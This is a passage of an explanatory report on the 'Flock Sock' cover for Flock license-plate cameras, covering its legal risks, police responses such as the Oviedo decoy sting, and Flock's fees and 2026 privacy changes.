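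Someone who sells finished covers would get little help from these cases, because a law against selling a plastic object would not ordinarily restrict speech.

### Do jokes and disclaimers help?

The sunburn joke gives SquidInk little legal protection. Judges and juries look at what a person meant, and few would take the joke literally. The remark about avoiding "troublesome labels" may be more damaging, because it shows that SquidInk had thought about criminal charges. A defense lawyer could argue instead that SquidInk was trying to keep people within the law, but a mistaken belief that something is legal is usually no defense.

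The irony would make a prosecution harder. SquidInk never directly asks anyone to cover a camera, and a prosecutor would have to prove criminal intent beyond a reasonable doubt from an obviously satirical text.

GFY's disclaimer is more useful because it describes a believable lawful use, covering a security camera by the user's own pool. But a disclaimer can't protect a designer whose other words contradict it. *Hit Man* also carried warnings, including that it was "for academic study only", and the appeals court thought they were meant to titillate readers rather than discourage them. A prosecutor could argue that GFY's name, a rude pun, shows its real purpose, but the name is much weaker evidence than a murder manual.

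Under Texas law, both the user and someone who intentionally helped can be guilty of the same offense, so the designer's statement that users are responsible for what they do with the tool would not rule out the designer's own liability.

### What MakerWorld forbids

MakerWorld's *Community Guidelines* prohibit "harmful or dangerous content" and models with illegal content, but they do not mention surveillance cameras. An anonymous user's copy of the rules that took effect in January 2025, in Diffchecker's *Makerworld Community Guidelines Changes*, also lists "illegal models or objects". The Sock does not clearly break that rule, since no known law bans owning one. According to the same copy, designers must disclose any risk of property damage, which SquidInk arguably does by warning about the plastic softening in the sun.

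MakerWorld uses human reviewers and software to enforce its rules. It can delete a model, take away the designer's earnings or close the account, and designers can appeal a suspension by email. As a private company, it could remove the Sock without violating the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. It is not known to have removed or commented on the Sock or any similar cover.

### Could MakerWorld be liable?

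US law gives MakerWorld much stronger protection than it gives SquidInk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars most lawsuits that treat a website as the publisher of something a user posted. It also overrides conflicting state laws, so it would probably block a Texas charge against MakerWorld for hosting the file. SquidInk wrote the listing and so could not use this defense.

Section 230 can protect a website even when its users cause serious harm. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), the Wisconsin Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit against a website where a man had found the gun he used in a mass shooting. A victim's daughter argued that the site's design made illegal sales easy, but the court held that Section 230 still applied.

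Section 230 does not protect a site from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, so it would not block a complaint that the Sock misuses Flock's name as a trademark. It also does not cover content the site creates itself. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were the company's own speech. A city could try the same argument if MakerWorld had actively promoted the Sock, but it would still have to show that the promotion broke some law.

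## How have police responded?

No police force appears to have commented publicly on the Flock Sock, possibly because no department has found one on a camera. The closest thing to an official view on blocking a lens is the St. Petersburg police's statement that Carl Gunn's sign protest was legal.

Police have reacted strongly to interference with Flock cameras in general. Intelligence offices told officers to patrol near the cameras, a Florida department put up printed fake cameras to catch vandals, and detectives looked for people who had broken a camera by using other cameras.

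### The fusion center bulletins

In summer 2026, several fusion centers, through which local, state and federal police share intelligence, sent officers bulletins about opposition to plate readers. The journalist Dan Boguslaw published the first of these, and 404 Media then obtained more through a public records request. They came from the Colorado Information Analysis Center, the Wisconsin Statewide Intelligence Center, the New Jersey State Police and two Florida centers, the Central Florida Intelligence Exchange and the North Florida Fusion eXchange.

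The bulletins circulated far beyond those states. 404 Media got its copies from a fusion center in New Mexico, and the New Jersey police had addressed theirs to a "nationwide ALPR working group". The same records included a summary of a 404 Media article about DeFlock that somebody had emailed to a list of FBI headquarters employees.

The main advice to officers was to "increase patrols around ALPR" sites. Analysts in North Florida listed seven cases of damaged or removed cameras in the state, predicted more, and urged officers to stay alert near the cameras. Analysts in Wisconsin described "extensive and ongoing chatter" on Facebook and TikTok about ways to "interfere with or physically destroy" the cameras.

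404 Media quotes nothing from the bulletins about putting covers on cameras, though "interfere with" is broad enough to include it. The North Florida analysts wrote their bulletin on July 28, more than two weeks before the first dated report of the Sock.

The Colorado analysts also warned about an Instagram user who posted daily videos of himself disabling cameras "until they're all gone". They wrote that a neo-Nazi group had tried to recruit people to sabotage cameras. They said the group had "since lost traction", but still cited it as a sign that violent extremists were "pursuing DeFlock efforts". 404 Media found no indication in the document that the group had attacked a camera.

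The Wisconsin analysts shared a weaker lead about a driver whom University of South Florida police had stopped in June. The police found a device that "could be used to identify the locations of Flock cameras". The analysts described the driver as active in the DeFlock movement and as the author of software that finds weaknesses in internet-connected devices. 404 Media quotes no accusation that the driver damaged a camera, and anyone can look up camera locations on DeFlock's public map.

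### How the bulletins linked protest to vandalism

The North Florida analysts included DeFlock's week of public meetings and protests in August in a bulletin about attacks on cameras, and noted that 11 Florida cities had "already signed up to participate". But they attributed the calls for destruction to groups other than DeFlock.

One of the bulletins that Boguslaw published said that the DeFlock movement itself encouraged supporters to disable or evade plate readers "by destroying cameras and covering license plates". DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, denies this. He told 404 Media that some of the activity came from accounts using the project's name without permission, which could explain why police blamed the project for strangers' posts.

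404 Media concluded that police were trying to tie political opponents of mass surveillance to vigilantes who destroy cameras. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, has made a similar complaint about fusion centers in general. It accuses them of monitoring activities that the First Amendment protects and of portraying racial-justice and environmental activists as threats. It also argues that the centers' reports have probably contributed to heavy-handed policing, because so many local and federal officers receive them.

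Police reasoned that attacks were increasing and officers needed to know about them. The North Florida analysts wrote that their bulletin was for "situational awareness". People were posting instructions for damaging cameras, and police don't need a warrant to read a public Instagram account.

A later Virginia case also raised a concern about officers' safety. *Va. Deputy Exchanges Gunfire With Suspect Accused of Torching Flock Cameras* (2026) reported in August that a New York man accused of burning several cameras allegedly shot at a deputy in Page County.

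These reasons justify watching a man who films himself breaking cameras, but they are poor reasons for telling officers which towns plan meetings about surveillance. Attending a town hall is not a step toward damaging a camera, and an officer who reads about the man and the meetings in the same bulletin may treat the people who attend as suspects.

404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* describes a warning from a Houston-area intelligence center whose members include the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The center advised officers to be vague about why they were using Flock, so that public records requests would not reveal sensitive information. It also suggested, without evidence, that people might use a website called HaveIBeenFlocked.com to retaliate. Following the advice would make improper searches harder to spot, as vague reasons such as "inv" did in other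 cities.

### The decoy cameras in Oviedo

Between July 23 and August 3, 2026, thieves took several Flock cameras from along Lockwood Boulevard in Oviedo, Florida, near Orlando. Police there went further than extra patrols by putting up replicas where the real cameras had been and watching them at night. An officer made the replicas, which could not collect data, at home on a personal 3D printer and donated them to the department, which does not own a printer.

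At 12:57 a.m. on Thursday, August 20, a police sergeant saw a man in black clothing, gloves and a face mask approach one of the decoys. According to the arrest affidavit described by News 6, the man cut the decoy from its mount with pruning shears and smashed it on the ground. He ran, but stopped when the sergeant turned on his emergency lights and shouted commands.

Police say the man, Evan Meyer, 24, admitted taking the shears from his father's garage to destroy the camera closest to his house. He had read criticism of Flock online and told officers the cameras made him feel there was a "constant eye" on him, as WFTV's *Man arrested in Oviedo for smashing fake police Flock camera* (2026) also reports.

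Police charged Meyer with three felonies: criminal mischief causing at least $1,000 in damage, grand theft of property worth between $750 and $5,000, and damaging or taking computer or electronic equipment. His bond was $7,500. 404 Media's *Man Charged With 3 Felonies For Breaking 3D-Printed ‘Decoy’ Flock Camera* (2026) estimated that the replica contained at most several dollars' worth of plastic.

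### What Meyer thought he was breaking

The camera was an inexpensive fake, and the felony charges depended on what Meyer believed about it. When officers asked what it would cost to replace, he guessed between $1,000 and $5,000. Police wrote in the arrest report that this proved he "knew it was an expensive real piece of equipment". At most, his answer showed that he had meant to destroy something valuable.

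American courts generally let prosecutors charge an attempt based on what the defendant believed, so a person who tries to steal a fake camera, believing it is real, can be guilty of attempting to steal a real one. 404 Media describes the theft charge as an attempt, but News 6 and WFTV list it as grand theft. Theft was also an odd charge because, according to the police, the man smashed the camera on the spot.

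The criminal mischief charge was weaker because Florida grades that offense by the damage done, and a high guess at the price of a piece of plastic does not raise its value. Even a real $800 camera would have reached the $1,000 threshold only if installation had cost another $200. The $800 figure would, however, have exceeded the $750 threshold for grand theft.

The arrest report, as 404 Media quotes it, gives $800 as the price of "our Flock camera", meaning a real one. News 6's original story mistakenly gave that figure as the value of the decoy.

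In mid-September, an assistant state attorney replaced the felony charges against Meyer with two second-degree misdemeanor charges, according to *Charges Against Man Who Destroyed 3D-Printed ‘Decoy’ Flock Camera Drastically Reduced* (Koebler, 2026). One is for maliciously damaging a "decoy pole camera", with damage of $200 or less, and the other is for petty theft of property worth less than $750. In Florida, a second-degree misdemeanor carries at most 60 days in jail.

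The new charges are based on the value of the decoy Meyer broke, not the real camera he meant to break. No verdict or plea has been found. If someone had put a Flock Sock on the decoy instead of smashing it, police would have had even less basis for charges.

### The mayor and the police chief

Oviedo's mayor, Megan Sladek, learned of the decoys from a resident who had seen them on the news. She wrote on Facebook that she was "speechless", but she also thought the police had done their job by catching someone who was destroying public property. Sladek, a lawyer and part-time mayor, told 404 Media that even if Meyer had known the camera was fake, "that would still make it art", and breaking it would still be vandalism.

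She was more concerned about when the decoys went up. On Monday, August 17, a majority of the city council had agreed to consider ending Oviedo's use of Flock, and the council had told staff to prepare a resolution. Sladek wanted to know whether police had made and installed the decoys before or after that discussion.

Police have given two different dates for installing the decoys. Police chief Dale Coleman said officers installed several on Sunday, August 16, and watched them every night until the arrest. In the affidavit, police wrote that they installed them at around 10 p.m. on Wednesday, August 19, less than three hours before Meyer arrived. Coleman's date is the day before the council discussed the cameras and started to turn against them, while the affidavit's is two days after. Both accounts could be partly right if officers added or moved decoys during the week.

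Records might settle the matter, but the department has refused to release any. It told 404 Media that there were no emails, text messages or meeting minutes from before the arrest about making the decoy. It also claimed that any records were exempt because of the criminal investigation.

Coleman approved the plan and defends it as ordinary police work. "If someone is selling drugs on a corner, we investigate it," he said in FOX 35 Orlando's *Oviedo police use fake Flock camera to catch vandalism suspect*. He told Sladek that his detectives had run many similar operations and knew how to do it lawfully. The department said it might put up more decoys if the vandalism continued. One driver, Gerry Patterson, told News 6 that police should tell the public when they use decoys, although doing so would make the decoys less effective.

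The chief also argued that the decoy cost almost nothing and saved money on real cameras. The printing may have been free, but the department also had to use officers' time, since he said they spent several nights watching the decoys. The savings are uncertain because the decoys had replaced stolen cameras, so that pole may have had no working camera for Meyer to destroy. Without the decoy, he might have attacked another camera nearby, since he complained to police that there were two near his home.

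The operation led to an arrest. 404 Media compares it to stings in which police left empty Amazon boxes on porches, which are not known to have caught anyone. But the operation may not have solved the original thefts. Sladek said nobody knew whether Meyer had taken the earlier camera at that spot, and all the charges against him concern the decoy.

### How other cameras led police to suspects

Elsewhere, investigators have used other cameras to find people accused of disabling a Flock camera. In Florida, an Atlantic Beach police officer noticed on June 29, 2026, that several Flock cameras had stopped working, and found that somebody had spray-painted some of them. Neighboring Neptune Beach and Jacksonville Beach also had damaged cameras.

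Surveillance video showed a red Mazda hatchback pulling into a parking lot near one of the cameras shortly after midnight. A person got out with a ladder, walked toward the camera and left a short time later. Investigators traced the car on other Flock cameras before those went offline too, according to WFTV's *Florida man accused of vandalizing Flock license plate cameras* (2026). Police arrested a 19-year-old man.

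The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which runs more than 150 Flock cameras and has had two vandalized, says the technology helps solve crimes. The beaches case supports that view, although the first lead came from ordinary surveillance video.

In July, deputies described a similar case, saying a Toyota driver disabled some Flock cameras but missed the ones that filmed him (Carscoops, *Deputies Say Toyota Driver Took Out Flock Cameras*, 2026).

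The investigation of Jeffrey Sovern, the engineer accused of disabling 13 cameras in Suffolk, Virginia, took much longer. According to *Air Force Engineer Charged In Alleged Flock Camera Destruction Spree* (Williams, 2026), the attacks took place over six months in 2025. The breakthrough came when a traffic camera recorded his gray pickup near a Flock camera that had suddenly failed. The Jalopnik article does not identify the traffic camera's maker, so it may not have been part of Flock's network.

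Being near one broken camera proves little, so police got a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to the truck. The tracker allegedly placed the truck near later camera failures. Police used that evidence to get a second warrant to search Sovern's home, where they say they found missing camera parts. He faces 13 counts of destroying property, six of petit larceny and six of possessing burglary tools, which included a pair of locking pliers. Sovern has not admitted wrongdoing.

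Detectives needed a judge's permission to track one truck by GPS, but police can search Flock's records for a vehicle without a warrant. Judge Mark Davis addressed this kind of difference in his January 2026 ruling on the lawsuit over plate readers in neighboring Norfolk. The cameras there had photographed the residents' cars hundreds of times, but the photographs were a few miles and 40 to 50 minutes apart, which left far larger gaps in the record of where they had been than a GPS tracker would. Davis warned that the balance could "tip the other way" as cameras become more numerous and capable.

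Prosecutors have kept bringing cases over damaged and stolen cameras. In November, DeFlock The USA's *St. Louis County Flock Camera Theft Raises Bigger Questions* (2026) reported charges against a man accused of cutting down and stealing Flock cameras.

### Asking for cameras that look less like Flock's

Some police would prefer cameras that people don't mistake for Flock's. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, also sells plate readers, and some cities have switched from Flock to Axon. On August 26, 2026, Axon held a webinar for police customers called "From backlash to trust". It later deleted the recording, but a YouTuber had saved a copy. *Cops Are Asking Axon to Make Their Cameras Look Different From Flock* (Cox, 2026) describes the recording.

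One participant, apparently a police officer, asked whether Axon might redesign its pole-mounted plate reader, the Outpost, "to not look exactly like the Flock camera". The participant thought this would help "with the optics while we batten down the hatches". Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, replied that the company was considering whether to "change the general shape".

Changing the shape of Axon's Outpost cameras might protect them from people who are angry at Flock in particular. It would do less to placate people who object to any warrantless record of their movements, because Outposts also record movements without a warrant. If the two companies' cameras are as alike as the questioner thought, a new shape could also stop a cover made for a Flock camera from fitting an Outpost, though nobody has reported trying a Sock on one.

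Smith said many customers had asked for something that looked different because of "all this blowback". He suggested another Axon product, the Lightpost, which attaches to an existing streetlight and is harder to vandalize "because it's up higher". He also raised the opposite idea of making plate readers more obvious, with signs that show where they are and explain the city's policies on using them.

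## How has Flock responded?

Flock does not appear to have commented publicly on the Flock Sock, and Jalopnik's article about it quotes nobody from the company. There is also no sign that Flock asked MakerWorld to remove the design or changed its cameras to keep covers off.

Flock came closest to discussing covered cameras when Business Insider asked about Dayton and other cities in dispute with the company. A spokesperson declined to discuss individual cities but warned that crime rises when the cameras are off, citing a 33% jump in car thefts in Richmond, California. A rise in one city is weak evidence because car thefts go up and down for many reasons.

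Gizmodo's *Flock Cameras Are Disappearing in Plain Sight* reports that local governments are hiding some cameras inside roadside signs that show drivers their speed. This may make them harder to cover, since a shell shaped for Flock's usual housing wouldn't work on a sign. But Gizmodo's evidence is one video posted on X, and the article presents the signs as a way to avoid public attention and vandals, not as a response to covers.

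### "Few reports of vandalism"

Flock's public statements about interference with its cameras are about damage. In the week before DeFlock's August protests, a spokesperson told 404 Media that damaging public safety equipment "is illegal and puts communities at risk". They added that people had every right to make their voices heard, and that Flock had seen "few reports of vandalism".

Flock had already made a similar claim in July, a month before the first dated report of the Sock. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Flock Camera Is Damaged?* (2026) called intentional damage "relatively uncommon" and blamed online videos for making it feel widespread. It also denied a rumor that the cameras contain precious metals, which suggests Flock thought some thieves wanted scrap rather than privacy. The post is partly an advertisement for a repair plan, so Flock had reason both to reassure customers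 and to remind them of the risk.

"Few" was a fair description at the time, but it soon became outdated. In the same article, 404 Media counted "a few dozen" cases, and DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, said vandalism "wasn't much of a thing until like a month ago". By August 21, Anderson had found vandalism in at least 36 states. Two weeks later, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Vigilantism comes for Flock* that people were cutting cameras down almost daily and that attacks had reached more than 50 "regions", a term he does not define.

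Whittaker still called the attacks "a drop in the ocean" of Flock's network. If vandals destroyed one camera every day for a year, Flock would lose about 0.3% of its 120,000 cameras. But a single town can lose a much larger share. Winona, Minnesota, lost all eight of its cameras in a few days.

### Who pays for a damaged or covered camera?

The customer usually pays to replace a lost, stolen or damaged camera, even though Flock owns the equipment. Under Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), the customer can request a new camera for a fee but gets no refund if it decides not to replace the old one. The City of Everett, Washington, signed a contract with the same replacement clause. Under the City of Louisville, Colorado's contract, the charges apply even when vandals caused the damage.

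According to Flock Safety's *Reinstall Fee Schedule*, a new camera now costs $800 after vandalism, theft or damage. A standard Flock pole costs another $500, and an "advanced" pole $2,000. These prices include labor. Flock charged less under some older contracts. Under the terms reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Theft and Damage Clause in Contracts*, it replaced equipment once for free and then charged $300 per camera.

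Police departments can avoid such bills by buying Flock's Camera Protection Plan, an annual add-on that covers repairs and replacements. Flock's July post does not give the plan's price.

These fees don't easily explain the loss in Winona, which Roepel (2026) reports as $24,000, or $3,000 per camera, in *This Town Had $24,000 Worth Of Flock Cameras Disappear Overnight*. Replacing eight cameras would cost $10,400 with standard poles or $22,400 with advanced poles, so the city may have had advanced poles, or officials may have valued the equipment in some other way.

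Flock lists no fee for removing a cover, but the closest listed charge is $350 for a technician's visit "for any other reason". Flock also charges customers when it has to clear foliage, so they already pay for at least one kind of blocked view. A city worker could remove a Sock for much less, probably without breaking the contract's ban on tampering with the hardware. But if the city calls Flock, removal could cost $350 of public money instead of SquidInk's "exactly $0", and some of that money would come from residents who object to paying for the cameras.

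Calling Flock could also take longer. The company says it monitors its devices and tries to respond to support requests within 72 hours. An average camera covered for that long would miss about 17,000 plate reads.

The city probably would not get credit for the lost time. Flock's 2025 terms gave customers a free day for each full day lost to certain interruptions. In August 2026, Flock specified that "Service Disruptions" means lost access to its website and excludes hardware problems (Haley, *Building on Trust*, 2026).

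### Is everyone who interferes with a camera committing a felony?

Langley told Anderson that people were being "amped up to go do something" without learning that it was a felony. He said anyone with concerns should take them to the city council.

To show when he is right, the table treats Flock's own prices as the owner's loss and compares them with the felony thresholds in three states. A court could choose a lower figure for the loss.

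| What Flock has to do | Fee | Texas | Florida and Arizona ($1,000 threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a technician to remove a cover | $350 | Misdemeanor | Below |
| Replace a camera | $800 | Misdemeanor | Below |
| Replace a camera and a standard pole | $1,300 | Misdemeanor | Above |
| Replace a camera and an advanced pole | $2,800 | Felony | Above |

As Langley said, sawing through a pole in Florida or Arizona may well be a felony. The $1,300 figure may also explain why Ed Kahle, who bent a pole in Apache Junction, Arizona, was charged with a felony.

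One harmless cover would not reach the felony threshold in any of the three states. But at $350 a visit, eight covers placed as part of a single scheme would cost a Texas city $2,800, which is enough for a felony there.

Even destroying a camera does not always lead to a felony conviction. Whittaker mentions a grand jury that declined to charge a person accused of destroying one. Prosecutors reduced Evan Meyer's felony charges over the Oviedo decoy to misdemeanors.

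### The legal threat to DeFlock and Langley's apology

Flock has been more aggressive toward Freeman, a critic who only made a map. On January 30, 2025, its lawyer Sarah Matz sent him a cease-and-desist letter (Matz, 2025, *DEFLOCK”- Cease and Desist*) demanding that he stop using the name DeFlock and confirm within five days that he would comply.

Matz wrote that Flock did not object to "the free dissemination of truthful information". She objected that DeFlock's map showed plate readers from several manufacturers under a name that suggested they were all Flock's. She argued that this weakened Flock's trademarks, and that the website's discussion of security flaws in plate readers harmed Flock's reputation by making its products look vulnerable. She also called the website false advertising.

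EFF's *Flock Safety C&D to DeFlock.me* records that Freeman refused, and the project still uses the name. Matz's main argument would be weak against the Flock Sock, because SquidInk designed it for Flock's cameras and does not attribute another company's products to Flock. The trademarks she listed are also longer names such as "Flock Safety", not "Flock" by itself. Flock could still object to the Flock Sock's name, but its threat to DeFlock achieved little, which may have made it less eager to try again.

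Langley went further than his lawyer in 2025, when he likened DeFlock and other opponents to "terrorists" in comments to Forbes. In August 2026 he apologized and called the remark "a mistake". Gizmodo dismissed the apology as part of a "hasty and uninspired" publicity campaign. Flock was losing customers at the time, so Langley had a business reason to apologize, but he did withdraw an accusation against people who had mostly gone to public meetings.

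### Seven days, but mostly for new customers

On August 13, 2026, Flock announced changes that address some of the complaints that led people to block cameras. The best-known change cuts the default storage period from 30 days to seven, but Langley wrote that existing customers would keep their current periods. In September, Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) confirmed that the new default applies only to new law enforcement customers. Businesses and homeowner associations keep their existing terms.

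Thousands of police departments can therefore keep storing license-plate reads for 30 days unless they choose to switch. Some can store them for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Law professor Andrew Ferguson points out in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that New Hampshire requires police to delete the data within minutes.

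Langley justified the shorter period by writing that more than 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. That means the seven-day concession causes police little difficulty, and it suggests that Flock could have shortened the period earlier.

Customers who adopt the seven-day period get a free feature called Evidence Mode, which preserves reads for longer investigations. *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, from the civil liberties group ACLU, warns that the feature's effect depends on how much it preserves. Langley described detectives saving "specific ALPR data" for an active investigation, which suggests a limited selection, but the ACLU quotes Flock as saying that "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved". Flock is about to require a case code for nearly every search. If the software automatically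 saves all the results, Evidence Mode could undo much of the benefit of a seven-day limit.

### New checks on police searches

By the end of 2026, Flock will require every police department to use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Only about a third of departments had adopted it voluntarily. Langley wrote that Flock would also lock out officers whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the same day that Flock was still considering the lockout.

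There is some evidence that the tool works. In August, the Savannah Police Department in Georgia fired six employees, four of them officers, over searches for friends and family and for letting an outside officer use the system. The department told Rankin and Lauer that Flock's audit function had alerted it. But nobody outside Flock has tested how much misuse the tool misses. The ACLU argues that a list of officers the tool caught can't show whether it catches 95% of offenders or 5%. Flock will not disclose the tool's criteria, saying officers could use them to avoid detection.

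A lockout also depends on an honest administrator, and in some towns the administrator is the police chief. Marci Bakely's former boyfriend, a police chief charged with stalking her, had searched for her plate hundreds of times. Bakely, an Air Force veteran in Georgia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she feared the changes were a "temporary Band-Aid".

The new case codes should be harder to fake than the vague reasons officers used to type, at least where supervisors compare them with real case files. Langley does not say whether Flock's software will check that a case exists. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that an officer who knows somebody reads the logs "behaves differently from one who knows they exist".

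Flock is also letting cities limit the kinds of crime for which outside agencies can search their cameras, so a city could allow searches for stolen cars but not for immigration enforcement. The ACLU doubts this will work because officers got around a similar filter that Flock tried in June 2025. They entered "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason for a search.

Flock had offered case codes since July 2025 but left them optional. Langley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had hoped local lawmakers would require the safeguards, but "they haven't". Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but said it was "completely backward" to rely on one company for protections that should be law.

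### What the changes leave out

None of these changes reduces the number of cars that Flock photographs or requires police to get a warrant. The Institute for Justice (2026) objected that police departments still decide how long to keep the data, and that there are often too few auditors to check searches properly. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) argues that companies should not decide "how much privacy we deserve". DeFlock rejected the whole approach in a post that Axios quotes: "No guardrails. No regulations." It promised that the cameras were "coming down".

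Ferguson was less dismissive. He told Rankin and Lauer that the changes were "better than the opposite", but he wanted judges to have some control over searches. The new checks could make a real difference to someone who mainly fears being tracked by a jealous officer.

### Changes since August

Flock revised its standard contract on August 21. According to Haley, its chief legal officer, the new terms expressly forbid customers from using the system to stalk or harass anyone. They also let Flock suspend a customer's or officer's access on reasonable suspicion, without first establishing a violation. However, Langley said in October that Flock had never dropped a police customer over abuse.

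On September 24, Flock announced that it had fixed the critical and high-severity flaws that the security firm Bishop Fox found when testing Flock's products. The fixes protect the stored license-plate data from hackers but do not limit what police can do with it.

Another contract change could help opponents more than any of the privacy features. Haley wrote that Flock had removed wording that barred cities from ending a contract for lack of funding when that lack was a discretionary budget decision. A council could now more easily get rid of its cameras by refusing to fund another year. But the new wording does not change contracts that cities have already negotiated separately, and Flock has objected when some cities ending their contracts wanted to remove the cameras themselves.
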